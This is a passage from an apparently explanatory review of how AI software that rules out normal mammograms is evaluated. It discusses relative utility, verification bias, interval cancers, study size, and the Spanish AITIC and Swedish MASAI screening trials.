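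The rates in the first column come from Larsen and colleagues. Fan and colleagues label the same three scenarios 30%, 50% and 70%, which understates how much reading the device would save. They describe a loss of around 10% in expected utility at a rule-out rate of 70%, but that loss occurs in the scenario that leaves 90% of exams unread.

All three ratios are far below 111. If 111 is right, the device almost certainly reduces expected utility at each of these thresholds, which is a stronger result than failing to show improvement.

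### Is 111 the right number for Europe?

There are good reasons to doubt it. In the Dutch study behind it, radiologists read a selected set of film mammograms in a laboratory, knowing that no patient depended on their decisions. The Dutch programme adopted the study's recommended recall rate of 2%, which was predicted to yield 4.52 cancers per 1,000 women. *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* (Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2011, soon after the change to digital mammography, the programme recalled 2.14% of women and found 6.3 cancers per 1,000, about 40% more than predicted.

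*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off during ordinary work. Twenty-one Dutch radiologists swiped a tablet after each exam to show how suspicious they found it, on a scale from −100 to 100, and made their recall decisions as usual. The researchers then followed the women for two years. The results cover 40,829 readings, including 315 of women with cancer.

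On average, each radiologist wanted to recall 2.26% of women. Raising that rate by half a percentage point would have found 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 exams, or one for every 36 extra recalls. Lowering it by the same amount would have lost 0.27 cancers per 1,000 exams, or one for every 19 recalls avoided. If these radiologists strike the best balance, their relative utility is between 18 and 35.

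At about 3%, close to Norway's recall rate, the new curve gives a relative utility of roughly 32. With 32 instead of 111, the device would increase expected utility rather than reduce it in the Norwegian scenarios where 50% or 70% of exams go unread. It would still reduce expected utility at 90%.

This doesn't establish that 32 is correct. The Dutch figures describe single radiologists, whereas Norway's recall rate results from two readings and a consensus meeting. Van der Waal and colleagues warn against transferring their results to other countries. They also describe their curve as similar to the older Dutch one, and both curves level off between recall rates of 2% and 3%. But the relative utility depends entirely on the curve's slope, and where a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in shape can change the slope severalfold.

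### The San Francisco counts

Bernstein and colleagues did not calculate break-even ratios for their 114,229 exams, but their counts are enough to calculate them. The last column shows the avoided false recalls, converted into cancers at the American rate of 162 recalls per cancer, minus the cancers lost.

| Threshold | Exams ruled out | False recalls avoided | Cancers lost | Avoided per cancer lost | Net effect, in cancers |
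|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 593 | 2 | 297 | +1.7 |
| 0.03 | 21% | 1,345 | 11 | 122 | −2.7 |
| 0.04 | 29% | 1,932 | 18 | 107 | −6.1 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 2,444 | 30 | 81 | −14.9 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 4,109 | 75 | 55 | −49.6 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 5,803 | 141 | 41 | −105.2 |

Only the lowest threshold passes, with two lost cancers. The device would still have passed with three but would have failed with four.

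The answer also depends heavily on the relative utility. At 227, the top of the range that Abbey and colleagues found, 0.02 is still the only threshold in the table that passes, and the device could rule out about a tenth of exams. At 66, the bottom of the range, every threshold up to 0.07 would pass, and the device could rule out 46% of exams.

### Do radiologists really strike the best balance?

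Both 162 and 111 rest on the assumption that radiologists already recall the right number of women. The Dutch programme is evidence against this, because it recalled about 1% of women until the 2005 study led it to aim for 2%. If 1% had been the best balance, the programme would have had no reason to change.

Researchers don't agree on the best recall rate either. Van der Waal and colleagues cite two American studies, one that put it at 12% to 14% and another at 7% to 9%. A published response to the second argued for 3% to 4% at one American centre. Radiologists may also recall women for reasons that have little to do with the women's interests, such as fear of being sued over a missed cancer, and a relative utility inferred from their behaviour would partly reflect that fear.

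Bernstein and colleagues object more broadly that relative utilities are hard to define and may be hard to justify "economically, ethically, and otherwise". Fan and colleagues concede that needing a baseline value is a disadvantage and that its uncertainty goes beyond statistical error. But any choice of threshold implies a relative utility, even if nobody states it. A programme that adopted the 0.05 threshold in San Francisco to reduce false recalls would be accepting that avoiding 81 of them is worth losing one cancer. If it refused to lose any cancers, however many false recalls it could avoid, it would be treating false recalls as harmless. Researchers can avoid choosing a value themselves by reporting the ratio of false recalls avoided to cancers lost, which each programme can compare with its own relative utility.

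### The value of reading time

Expected utility does not count the reading time a device saves, although saving time is the main reason to use one. Fan and colleagues reply that the losses are small at low rule-out rates and that the saved time may make up for them.

The Norwegian counts allow a comparison of that time with the cancers lost. With a relative utility of 111, leaving 50% of exams unread saves about 123,000 readings, and the net harm is equivalent to missing about 11 cancers after allowing for the avoided false recalls. That is about 11,300 readings saved per cancer, or 78 hours at the 25 seconds that radiologists in the Oslo trial took to read a normal exam.

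| Step | Net loss, in cancers | Readings saved | Reading time saved per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 50% unread | 10.9 | 123,000 | 78 hours |
| From 50% to 70% unread | 10.4 | 49,000 | 33 hours |
| From 70% to 90% unread | 56.4 | 49,000 | 6 hours |

The last step causes almost three-quarters of the total loss. A programme might accept the first step if the 78 hours let radiologists see recalled women sooner, but it's hard to imagine one losing a cancer to save six hours of reading. The overall figures, a 10% loss for a 90% cut in reading, don't show this difference.

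### Unequal cancers and unequal recalls

A single relative utility counts every detected cancer as equally valuable, so a device's ratio understates its value if it mostly misses cancers that would never have caused harm. Fan and colleagues note that the figure of 162 also does not account for breast density, the type of lesion, or each woman's demographic group and risk. They suggest estimating a separate relative utility for each subgroup. That would require a reliable slope for each, and even the Dutch study, with more than 40,000 readings, gave only a rough slope for all women together.

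False recalls also vary in burden, as some end after one extra X-ray and others lead to a biopsy. In the simulation by Pedemonte and colleagues, the device avoided a much larger share of false recalls than of benign biopsies, so the recalls it prevented were mostly the less burdensome ones. A relative utility based on the average false recall would overstate the benefit of preventing these recalls.

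### If radiologists adapt

All of these calculations still assume consistent behaviour. If they give a lower bound, as Fan and colleagues expect, a simulated gain in expected utility shows that the new workflow is better, but a simulated loss doesn't prove that it is worse.

In theory, ruling out half of all exams, nearly all of them normal, roughly halves Q among the rest. The best operating point then lies where the ROC curve is about half as steep, which means recalling a larger share of the retained women. Radiologists would find some cancers they used to miss, offsetting some of the lost ones, but some of the avoided false recalls would return.

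In Larsen and colleagues' scenario with 50% of exams unread, 45 women with retained exams had gone to a consensus meeting, been sent home and later developed interval cancer. Recalling 11 of them without any more false recalls would have made the device break even at a relative utility of 111. Larsen and colleagues suggest that showing the AI score at the meeting might help, though the software would then also be a reading aid.

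Fan and colleagues recommend a reader study in which radiologists give confidence ratings, which would show the whole ROC curve with the device instead of one simulated point. They add that even a clear gain in expected utility may not be enough to show that a device is safe and effective.

The break-even ratio is practical to calculate for past exams because both of its counts come from women whom radiologists recalled, and follow-up tests have usually established which of them had cancer. Once a programme stops reading AI-negative exams, radiologists no longer recall those women, so neither count is available.

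## Finding out which ruled-out women had cancer

In screening, doctors usually take biopsies only after a recall, so a cancer in a ruled-out exam stays unknown until it causes symptoms or shows up at the next screen. Even then, researchers learn of a diagnosis made at another hospital only if a cancer registry reports it to them.

### Verification bias

Simple accuracy figures can be badly wrong when a test result influences who gets the definitive examination. Statisticians call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients scanned for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients. Of these, 75 agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway, which finds cancer in five.

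Counting only the confirmed cancers gives a sensitivity of 50 / 55, or 91%. But the five missed cancers came from a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so the whole group probably contains about 50. Scaling up the abnormal group likewise gives 67 cancers, and the sensitivity falls to 67 / 117, or 57%. If researchers assume that everyone without a biopsy is healthy, the NPV is also too high, at 395 / 400, or 98.8%. The better estimate is 350 / 400, or 87.5%.

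A rule-out device in routine use would produce an extreme version of this bias. Suppose BreastScreen Norway had used one to remove 70% of the million exams that Hovda and colleagues analysed. Radiologists could have found up to 5,870 cancers among the retained exams, and nobody would have found any among the 712,000 ruled-out exams. Based only on cancers found at screening, the device would have had a sensitivity and an NPV of 100%, and so would a device that removed exams at random.

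Scaling up from a few verified patients works poorly when a test misses few cancers. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, 87% if one did, and 100% if none did. Taking biopsies from healthy women with normal mammograms would also be hard to justify. Researchers therefore use biopsies to check the recalled women and follow the rest to see who develops cancer. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call this differential verification and warn that it can inflate both sensitivity and specificity.

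In studies of past exams, the radiologists' decisions determined who had a biopsy, so the bias can work for or against the software. If the radiologists and the software both missed a cancer, the exam counts as a correct rule-out until the cancer is diagnosed. If only the software flagged an exam, the woman had no further tests, as the Danish study *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* points out. If she had cancer, the flag counts as a false alarm until the cancer is diagnosed.

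### How long to wait

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured the sensitivity of double reading by radiologists over different lengths of follow-up, using exams from three Swedish regions. Sensitivity was 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48. The longer periods include cancers found at later screens, many of which were probably too small to see at the first screen or had not yet developed.

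The radiologists outperformed all three AI systems in the study with 12 and 24 months of follow-up, but performed about the same with 36. Schurz and colleagues conclude that follow-up shorter than 36 months favours radiologists. A short period does leave out cancers that only the software would have flagged, but equal performance at 36 months doesn't show that 36 months is the correct length. Long follow-up also rewards software for giving high scores to women who will develop cancer later, which is different from detecting a tumour that is already there. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, another Danish study, reports a sensitivity of 31.5% for first readers and 35.9% for the AI when next-round and later cancers are counted.

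The length of follow-up mostly matches the screening interval. American studies usually follow women for one year, which *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* calls arbitrary, and Norwegian studies usually follow them for two. Britain counts interval cancers for 40 months instead of 36 because invitations sometimes go out late, according to *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*.

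For a device already in use, follow-up should include the next screen. The cancers that radiologists would have found among the ruled-out exams are mostly small. In the Norwegian data, the invasive ones had a median diameter of 10 mm. Some of these cancers might cause no symptoms for two years, and a study that stopped just before the next screen would count the women who had them as cancer-free.

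Including the next screen creates another problem, because it also finds many new cancers. In the British study of 115,973 women described earlier, the next screen found 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women. The Norwegian device would have lost 0.15 cancers per 1,000 ruled-out women. Even if new cancers were much rarer among ruled-out women than in the British group, the lost cancers would add only slightly to the total, and researchers would need a comparison group to detect the increase.

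### Women who drop out of the records

Some women move away, change hospitals or stop attending. Researchers often exclude them because they can't tell whether these women stayed free of cancer. Bernstein and colleagues kept only exams with at least 12 months of imaging follow-up in the same health system. Pedemonte and colleagues were stricter and counted a woman without a biopsy as healthy only if she had another exam at least two years later.

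These exclusions can distort the results in either direction. In the constructed cohort of 100,000 women, the device rules out 59,615 exams and misses 35 of 700 cancers. If a study loses a fifth of the healthy women at random, sensitivity and specificity don't change, but the false omission rate rises from 0.59 to 0.73 per 1,000 because the same 35 cancers are divided by fewer exams. If ten of the women with missed cancers also went to another hospital for their diagnosis and dropped out of the study, the rate would fall to 0.52 per 1,000 and sensitivity would appear to be 96.4% instead of 95%. The second error is more worrying because it makes the device look better than it is, and researchers can't detect it from the remaining data.

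Pedemonte and colleagues faced this problem at the screening company ONsite, which had no records of interval cancers. Their device retained all 330 known cancers there, but they warn that this result overestimates its absolute sensitivity. The radiologists' sensitivity of 97.6% at the same sites is too high for the same reason.

A cancer registry solves much of the problem, because it records diagnoses wherever they are made. Norway's registry runs the screening programme itself. *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* estimated that under 5% of US mammography facilities could link their exams to cancer diagnoses, though that estimate is old. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that local British databases could lack interval cancers, so the study added randomly chosen known cases until each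 service matched its nationally reported rate. It also replaced most women who had no follow-up with similar women who did. These adjustments give a realistic number of interval cancers, but they can't show whether the women without follow-up were different from those with it.

### A million Norwegian exams, counted two ways

The Norwegian study's strengths are its size and registry follow-up. It covered 1,017,208 exams from ten breast centres between 2004 and 2021, with 5,977 screen-detected and 1,812 interval cancers. The device's results depend heavily on whether the interval cancers are counted. The sensitivities and rates per 1,000 exams in the table are calculated from the published counts.

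| Exams ruled out | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them | Sensitivity, screen-detected only | Sensitivity, both kinds | Cancers per 1,000 ruled-out exams, screen-detected only | Cancers per 1,000 ruled-out exams, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 342 | 99.6% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 107 | 625 | 98.2% | 90.6% | 0.15 | 1.03 |
| 80% | 200 | 838 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 0.25 | 1.28 |
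| 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 92.9% | 80.2% | 0.46 | 1.68 |

When the device rules out 70% of exams, it misses 1.8% of the screen-detected cancers but 34.5% of the interval cancers. Counting interval cancers as well as screen-detected ones therefore lowers its sensitivity from 98% to 91% and raises its false omission rate from 0.015% to 0.103%, or from one ruled-out woman in 6,650 to one in 970.

With a million exams, the 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at roughly 97.9% to 98.5% for the higher sensitivity and 90.0% to 91.2% for the lower one. The choice of which cancers to count therefore affects the estimate far more than sampling error does. Published results are also hard to compare because studies make this choice differently. Of six studies in the review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two counted only screen-detected cancers, while the other four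 also counted interval cancers over 12 or 24 months.

Neither figure measures the sensitivity of the whole programme. The 91% counts 1,187 retained exams with interval cancers as successes for the device, but radiologists had already read those exams without finding the cancer. Unless they read them differently, the programme's sensitivity would fall from 76.7% to 75.4%, because it would no longer find the 107 cancers and would find no additional ones.

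### Do interval cancers count against the device?

The main argument for leaving out interval cancers is that radiologists missed them too. The ruled-out women would have had 0.88 interval cancers per 1,000 even without the device, so attributing all 732 cancers to the device would make it look almost seven times as harmful as it is compared with existing practice.

Many interval cancers were also invisible on the screening mammogram. In Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss interval cancers and found no abnormality in 69%. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, the share was 61%. No reader could have found these cancers, so the women lost no chance of detection when their exams were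 ruled out.

The characteristics of the Norwegian tumours support the same conclusion. Of the interval cancers that the device would have ruled out, 39% were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking and usually the fastest-growing grade, compared with 25% of the interval cancers in the 3% of exams with the highest scores. Hovda and colleagues take this as a sign that cancers missed by both the software and the radiologists grow fast. Many probably became large enough to see only after the screening exam.

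But some interval cancers were visible, and a better radiologist might have found them. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 interval cancers from a trial in Bergen. Three radiologists, who knew where each tumour was later found, sorted the cancers by what the screening images showed. The paper then compares their classifications with scores from Transpara, the AI system tested at UCLA.

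| What the screening images showed | All 46 cancers | The 19 with low AI scores (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious finding, a probable reader error | 8 | 1 |
| Subtle finding that might have justified a recall | 10 | 3 |
| Non-specific finding, no reason to recall | 9 | 3 |
| Nothing that justified a recall | 19 | 12 |

Four of the 19 low-scoring cancers showed at least a subtle sign worth considering for recall. If the same share applied to the 625 Norwegian interval cancers, about 130 would have been potentially detectable. With so few cases, the number could be from about 40 to 285. The Bergen women also had tomosynthesis, and the AI system was different. The reviewers knew where each tumour was, which probably made faint signs easier to see, so the true number may be towards the low end.

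Adding these 130 to the 107 that radiologists found gives about 240 cancers that excellent readers might detect among the ruled-out exams. This is a more useful estimate of the possible harm than 732. It matters because readers can improve, for example with reading aids, and a programme that removes 70% of exams gives up any such improvement for the women whose exams it removes.

Both counts are therefore necessary, because the screen-detected cancers show how many cancers a programme would miss that its radiologists now find, while the total shows the risk that remains after a normal result, which a woman needs to know if she later notices a lump. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) describes a sensible compromise, which is to report interval cancers as a separate class instead of calling them positive or negative.

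### Counting next-round cancers in Australia

In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023) also included cancers from the next screening round. They studied women who had their first screen at a Melbourne service of BreastScreen Australia in 2017 and followed them through the next round, in 2019. They treated only Transpara's highest score, 10, as positive, so a rule-out device with the same threshold would remove 89% of the exams.

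Radiologists found 54 invasive cancers in 2017. Another 12 were found between screens and 16 at the 2019 screen. Three experienced radiologists reviewed the 2017 images for these 28 later cancers, at first without seeing the AI results. The team counted only the 13 that showed some sign on those images. The last row of the table adds the other 15, using the published counts.

| Invasive cancers counted | Number | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI sensitivity | Cancers per 1,000 exams scored 1–9 |
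|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in 2017 | 54 | 100% | 94.4% | 0.4 |
| Plus interval cancers with visible signs | 63 | 85.7% | 92.1% | 0.7 |
| Plus 2019 cancers with visible signs | 67 | 80.6% | 88.1% | 1.2 |
| Plus interval and 2019 cancers without signs | 82 | 65.9% | 73.2% | 3.3 |

The radiologists look better than the software in the first row and worse in all the others. Their 100% is true by definition, because the first row includes only cancers that they found. The differences in the first three rows were too small to rule out chance.

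Counting only visible cancers is fairer to both readers than the first or last row, but it makes the result depend on the reviewers' judgement. The software gave a score of 10 to all five interval cancers that the reviewers considered clear misses, which suggests it could have helped as a reading aid. As a rule-out device at this threshold, it would have missed three invasive cancers and one ductal carcinoma in situ that radiologists had found. One was a 29 mm grade 3 tumour with enlarged lymph nodes, in a woman whom both readers had recalled. Waugh and colleagues concluded that at least one radiologist should read every exam.

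These calculations left out some cancers. The software couldn't score 296 exams for technical reasons, including three from women with screen-detected cancers and two from women with interval cancers. A clinic would have to send such exams to a radiologist. The team also excluded three women whom radiologists had recalled for a harmless abnormality. Ultrasound then found a cancer elsewhere that was invisible on the mammogram. A rule-out device that prevented such a recall would also prevent the chance discovery of the cancer, so an evaluation of the whole workflow should count these cases.

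### How many cancers a study needs

Early studies were often too small to show that a device was safe, even when it missed no cancers. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (2020), Lång, Dustler and colleagues ran an early version of Transpara on 9,581 exams from Malmö in Sweden. The exams included 68 screen-detected cancers, none of which were among the 1,829 exams with a score of 1 or 2.

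If a device misses none of the n cancers in a study, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A device that misses a share m of cancers has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of missing none of the n cancers. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives approximately 3/n. Any higher miss rate would produce zero misses less than 5% of the time.

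For Malmö, 3/68 is 4.4%, so the study shows only that sensitivity for screen-detected cancers was probably above 95.6%. For the ruled-out exams, the upper limit is 3/1,829, or 1.6 cancers per 1,000. That is well below the 7.1 per 1,000 in the whole group, so the software was better than removing exams at random. The main analysis left out interval cancers, but Lång and colleagues report that none later appeared among women with a score of 1 or 2.

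In Malmö, ruling out exams with scores of 1 to 5 removed 53% of exams and missed seven of the 68 cancers, or 10.3%, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 18%. Six of the seven were clearly visible to a review panel. Newer software does much better, so the Malmö miss rate is now mostly of historical interest. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) tested a later version of Transpara and found 15 of 949 screen-detected cancers, or 1.6%, among exams with scores of 1 to 5.

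The rule of three can also help plan a study's size. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above a chosen floor, a study needs about 3 / (1 − floor) cancers if the device misses none of them. The 3 becomes 4.7 if the device misses one cancer and 10.5 if it misses five. The exam counts below assume seven cancers per 1,000 women.

| Sensitivity floor | Cancers needed with no misses | Exams needed with no misses | Cancers needed with five misses | Exams needed with five misses |
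|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 8,600 | 210 | 30,000 |
| 97% | 100 | 14,300 | 350 | 50,000 |
| 98% | 150 | 21,400 | 526 | 75,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 42,900 | 1,051 | 150,000 |

Planning for zero misses is risky because a device with a true sensitivity of 98% would miss none of 60 cancers only about 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that the device's sensitivity exceeds a 95% floor, researchers would need about 240 cancers, which would take about 34,000 exams, and could accept up to six misses.

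The floor also has to specify which cancers count. When the Norwegian device rules out 70% of exams, it easily meets a 95% floor for screen-detected cancers but fails when interval cancers are included. A larger study would not change that, nor would it make up for missing records. The 330 cancers at ONsite gave a lower confidence limit of 98.9%, but only for the kinds of cancer the company could track.

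### Using samples with extra cancers

Few research teams can process 40,000 exams to obtain 300 cancers, so many use an enriched sample that includes all the available cancers but only some of the healthy women. Such a sample can give the right sensitivity, but researchers have to recalculate the NPV at the real prevalence.

Koch and colleagues matched each of the screen-detected and interval cancers from one Norwegian hospital, all of which they included at the start, to ten negative exams. After exclusions, they had 1,254 cancers and 12,642 negative exams. Of these, 89 cancers and 7,386 negative exams scored 1 to 5. Ruling out those scores gives a sensitivity of 92.9% for the two kinds of cancer combined and a specificity of 58.4%. In the sample, the NPV is 7,386 / 7,475, or 98.8%, which means 11.9 cancers per 1,000 ruled-out exams.

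That rate is far too high for ordinary screening. The million Norwegian exams included about 130 healthy women for each one with cancer, compared with ten in this sample. Each negative exam therefore has to count as about 13. The 7,386 negative exams become roughly 95,000, while the 89 cancers stay the same. The rate falls to 0.94 per 1,000 and the NPV rises to 99.91%, which matches the result of the NPV formula at the real prevalence.

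This reweighting works well if the sample is otherwise representative. Schurz and colleagues tested it on Swedish exams from 2017. One dataset contained 867 exams of women with cancer and all 40,022 exams of healthy women. The other contained the same 867 exams but only 4,334 exams of healthy women. After reweighting, the smaller dataset gave almost the same accuracy figures and margins of error as the larger one.

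Careless selection of exams can make AI look more accurate than it is. When Schurz and colleagues combined cancers from early years with healthy exams from later ones, all three AI systems appeared significantly more accurate than they were, mainly because the X-ray machines and their software had changed in between. Researchers may also inflate accuracy by choosing obvious cancers and unusually clear normal exams. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 studies in which designs that selected patients and healthy people separately overestimated test performance about threefold.

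The mix of cancers has to be realistic too. Interval cancers made up 24% of the cancers in Koch and colleagues' sample, close to the 23% in the million exams, so the overall sensitivity needs little correction. If the sample had included only screen-detected cancers, the sensitivity would have been 98.4%, and adding more healthy women to the calculation would not have lowered it.

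## Prospective trials of screening with unread AI-negative exams

A trial can count the cancers that a rule-out device misses if radiologists also read the exams it removes. The Spanish AITIC trial (Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Program in Córdoba) took this approach. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes its design and results.

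Between March 2022 and January 2024, 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 took part, 17,333 with ordinary digital mammography and 13,968 with tomosynthesis. Every exam went through two reading strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara 1.7 first scored it from 1 to 10. Exams with scores of 1 to 7 received a normal result without being read, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy left 19,917 exams unread, but the standard readers read them all, so a woman with a cancer that the software scored low could still be recalled.

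### More cancers, more recalls and fewer readings

| 31,301 women | Standard strategy | AI strategy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist readings | 62,602 | 22,768 | −63.6% |
| Screen-detected cancers | 198 | 228 | +15.2% |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 4.2% | 4.8% | about +15% |

The team had set a relative noninferiority margin of 5%. To pass, the AI strategy had to find at most 5% fewer cancers and recall at most 5% more women, after allowing for sampling error. It passed on detection, where it was significantly better, and failed on recall. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that recall was noninferior, but a rise of 14.8% can't meet a 5% margin.)

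Nearly all of the change came from digital mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women and recall by 1.3 percentage points. Both stayed about the same in tomosynthesis. Readings fell by 62.1% for mammography and 65.5% for tomosynthesis.

The paired design made a trial of this size conclusive. Both strategies found 174 of the cancers, which cancel out in the comparison, leaving 54 that only the AI strategy found and 24 that only the standard strategy found. That split is very unlikely to be due to chance. If two separate groups of 31,301 women had produced 228 and 198 cancers, the difference would not have been significant, because chance differences between the groups would have added too much noise.

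AITIC also shows that the consistent-behaviour assumption can fail. Under that assumption, recalls and detected cancers could only have fallen, but both rose in Córdoba. The published predictive values imply 1,501 recalls in the standard strategy and 1,723 in the AI strategy. The AI-strategy recalls amount to 15.1% of the women whose exams the software retained. Even if every standard recall had come from those exams, the standard readers would have recalled only 13.2% of them. The radiologists in the AI strategy had both the software's support and a shorter worklist, so the trial doesn't show which of the two made them recall more women.

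The extra recalls use up much of the time saved. At 25 seconds per normal exam, as in the Oslo trial, 39,834 fewer readings save about 280 hours. At the Norwegian estimate of roughly an hour of radiologist time per recalled woman, 222 more recalls take about 220 hours. The actual net saving is probably larger, since tomosynthesis takes longer to read, but it is far below 63.6% of the radiologists' work.

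### The 11 cancers among the unread exams

Of the 24 cancers that only the standard strategy found, 11 were among the 19,917 unread exams. These counts are enough to calculate the performance of the rule-out step for screen-detected cancers:

false omission rate = 11 / 19,917 = 0.055%, or 0.55 per 1,000 ruled-out exams

relative sensitivity = (198 − 11) / 198 = 94.4%

LR− = (11 / 198) / (19,906 / 31,103) = 0.087

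The first figure is a net false omission rate, because radiologists had recalled all 11 cancers. The device missed 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found, but with so few cases the true share could range from about 3% to 10%.

The 198 cancers are the fairer basis for calculating sensitivity and LR− because they come from one pair of unaided readings applied to every exam. Using all 252 cancers would raise the device's sensitivity to 95.6% and lower its LR− to 0.068, but radiologists read each retained exam four times, twice with AI support, and each ruled-out exam only twice, without it. A cancer that was visible only to a radiologist with AI support could therefore be counted only if the software had retained the exam.

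The result is close to retrospective estimates for the same software. In the Norwegian simulation by Larsen and colleagues, leaving the exams with the lowest 70% of scores unread would have missed 33 of 752 screen-detected cancers (4.4%). Newer software may do better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but this increase doesn't show how many cancers remain among the lowest scores.

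Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams. The workload figures imply about 9,150 unread tomosynthesis exams and 10,760 unread mammograms, so the false omission rates were roughly 1.0 and 0.2 per 1,000. If the two rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. One possible reason is that tomosynthesis lets radiologists see subtle tumours that the software still scores low. If standard reading found about 6.3 cancers per 1,000 in tomosynthesis, as it did overall, the device missed around a tenth of them. In the Norwegian tomosynthesis analysis that Yao and Chae describe, the figure was 2.7% for a similar cut in reading. A programme that uses tomosynthesis shouldn't rely on results from ordinary mammography, or on either of these figures alone.

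The recall rules in Córdoba may have made the loss look larger than it would be elsewhere. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, the programme has no consensus meeting or arbitration and recalls a woman if either reader wants to. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) says that 91% of the missed cancers were detected by only one of the two standard readers, which fits ten of the 11. In Norway or Germany, a consensus meeting might have dismissed some of those ten, and fewer of the missed cancers would then have been due to the device.

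### The gain from AI support hides the loss

The AI strategy changed two things at once. It removed low-scoring exams from reading, and it gave radiologists AI support for the others. The counts separate the two effects:

| Step | Change | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything without AI | – | 198 |
| Nobody reads exams scored 1–7 | −11 | 187 |
| AI-supported readers pass over cancers in retained exams | −13 | 174 |
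| AI-supported readers find further cancers in retained exams | +54 | 228 |

AI-supported reading detected a net 41 more cancers, and the rule-out step lost 11. If the programme had removed the same exams and unaided radiologists had read the rest as before, it would have found 187 cancers, 5.6% fewer than standard reading. That loss exceeds the trial's 5% margin even before allowing for sampling error.

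For tomosynthesis, the cancers gained through AI-supported reading completely masked those lost by leaving two-thirds of exams unread. Total detection was stable, with a net gain of only two or three cancers. Since the rule-out step lost nine, AI-supported reading must have gained about 11 or 12.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, quotes the trial team's argument that radiologists miss more cancers without AI, and compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54, because the AI-supported radiologists also failed to recall 13 cancers that the standard readers recalled. More importantly, all 54 cancers were in exams that radiologists read, so a programme could have detected them by using the software as a reading aid while radiologists still read every exam.

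The fair comparison for a rule-out device is therefore with radiologists who read every exam with the same AI support. If such readers had also found the 11 cancers, they would have detected 239, and the rule-out step would have missed 4.6% of those. They might have found a few more with the software's help, or fewer if a low score had reassured them. AITIC had no group that read this way, so the exact loss is unknown.

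An intermediate option is to have one radiologist read the low-scoring exams. If ten of the 11 cancers were visible to only one of two readers, a single reader would find about six on average. This would take 19,917 readings, which at 25 seconds each is about 23 hours of reading per cancer found. Total readings would still be 32% lower than with standard double reading.

The number of extra cancers may overstate the benefit of finding them. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ. These percentages fit a rise from 158 to 174 invasive cancers and from 40 to 54 in situ, so nearly half of the net gain was in situ disease, some of which would never have caused harm. OncoDaily describes most of the 11 lost cancers as subtle, but that reveals little about how dangerous they were.

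### Why AITIC can't attribute interval cancers

A paired trial can't show how many interval cancers each strategy would lead to on its own, although these seem to be the natural test of a rule-out device because a missed cancer matters most if it grows before anyone finds it. Each woman goes through both strategies, and doctors treat any cancer that either one leads them to diagnose. The trial therefore can't show what would have happened under the AI strategy alone to the 24 women whose cancers only the standard readers found, or under standard reading alone to the 54 whose cancers only the AI strategy found.

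The interval cancers that do appear are the ones both strategies missed. They count equally against each strategy, so the two interval cancer rates would be the same even if one strategy were much worse.

Follow-up of the 19,917 women would still help estimate their total risk after a low score. If interval cancers occurred at 0.88 per 1,000, the rate among ruled-out women in the million Norwegian exams, these women would have about 18 within two years. Adding these to the 11 would bring the gross false omission rate to about 1.4 per 1,000.

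### MASAI kept one radiologist on low-scoring exams

To compare interval cancers between screening strategies, researchers need a separate group of women for each strategy. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read exams with Transpara scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the scores, along with marks on suspicious areas for scores of 8 and above. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI.

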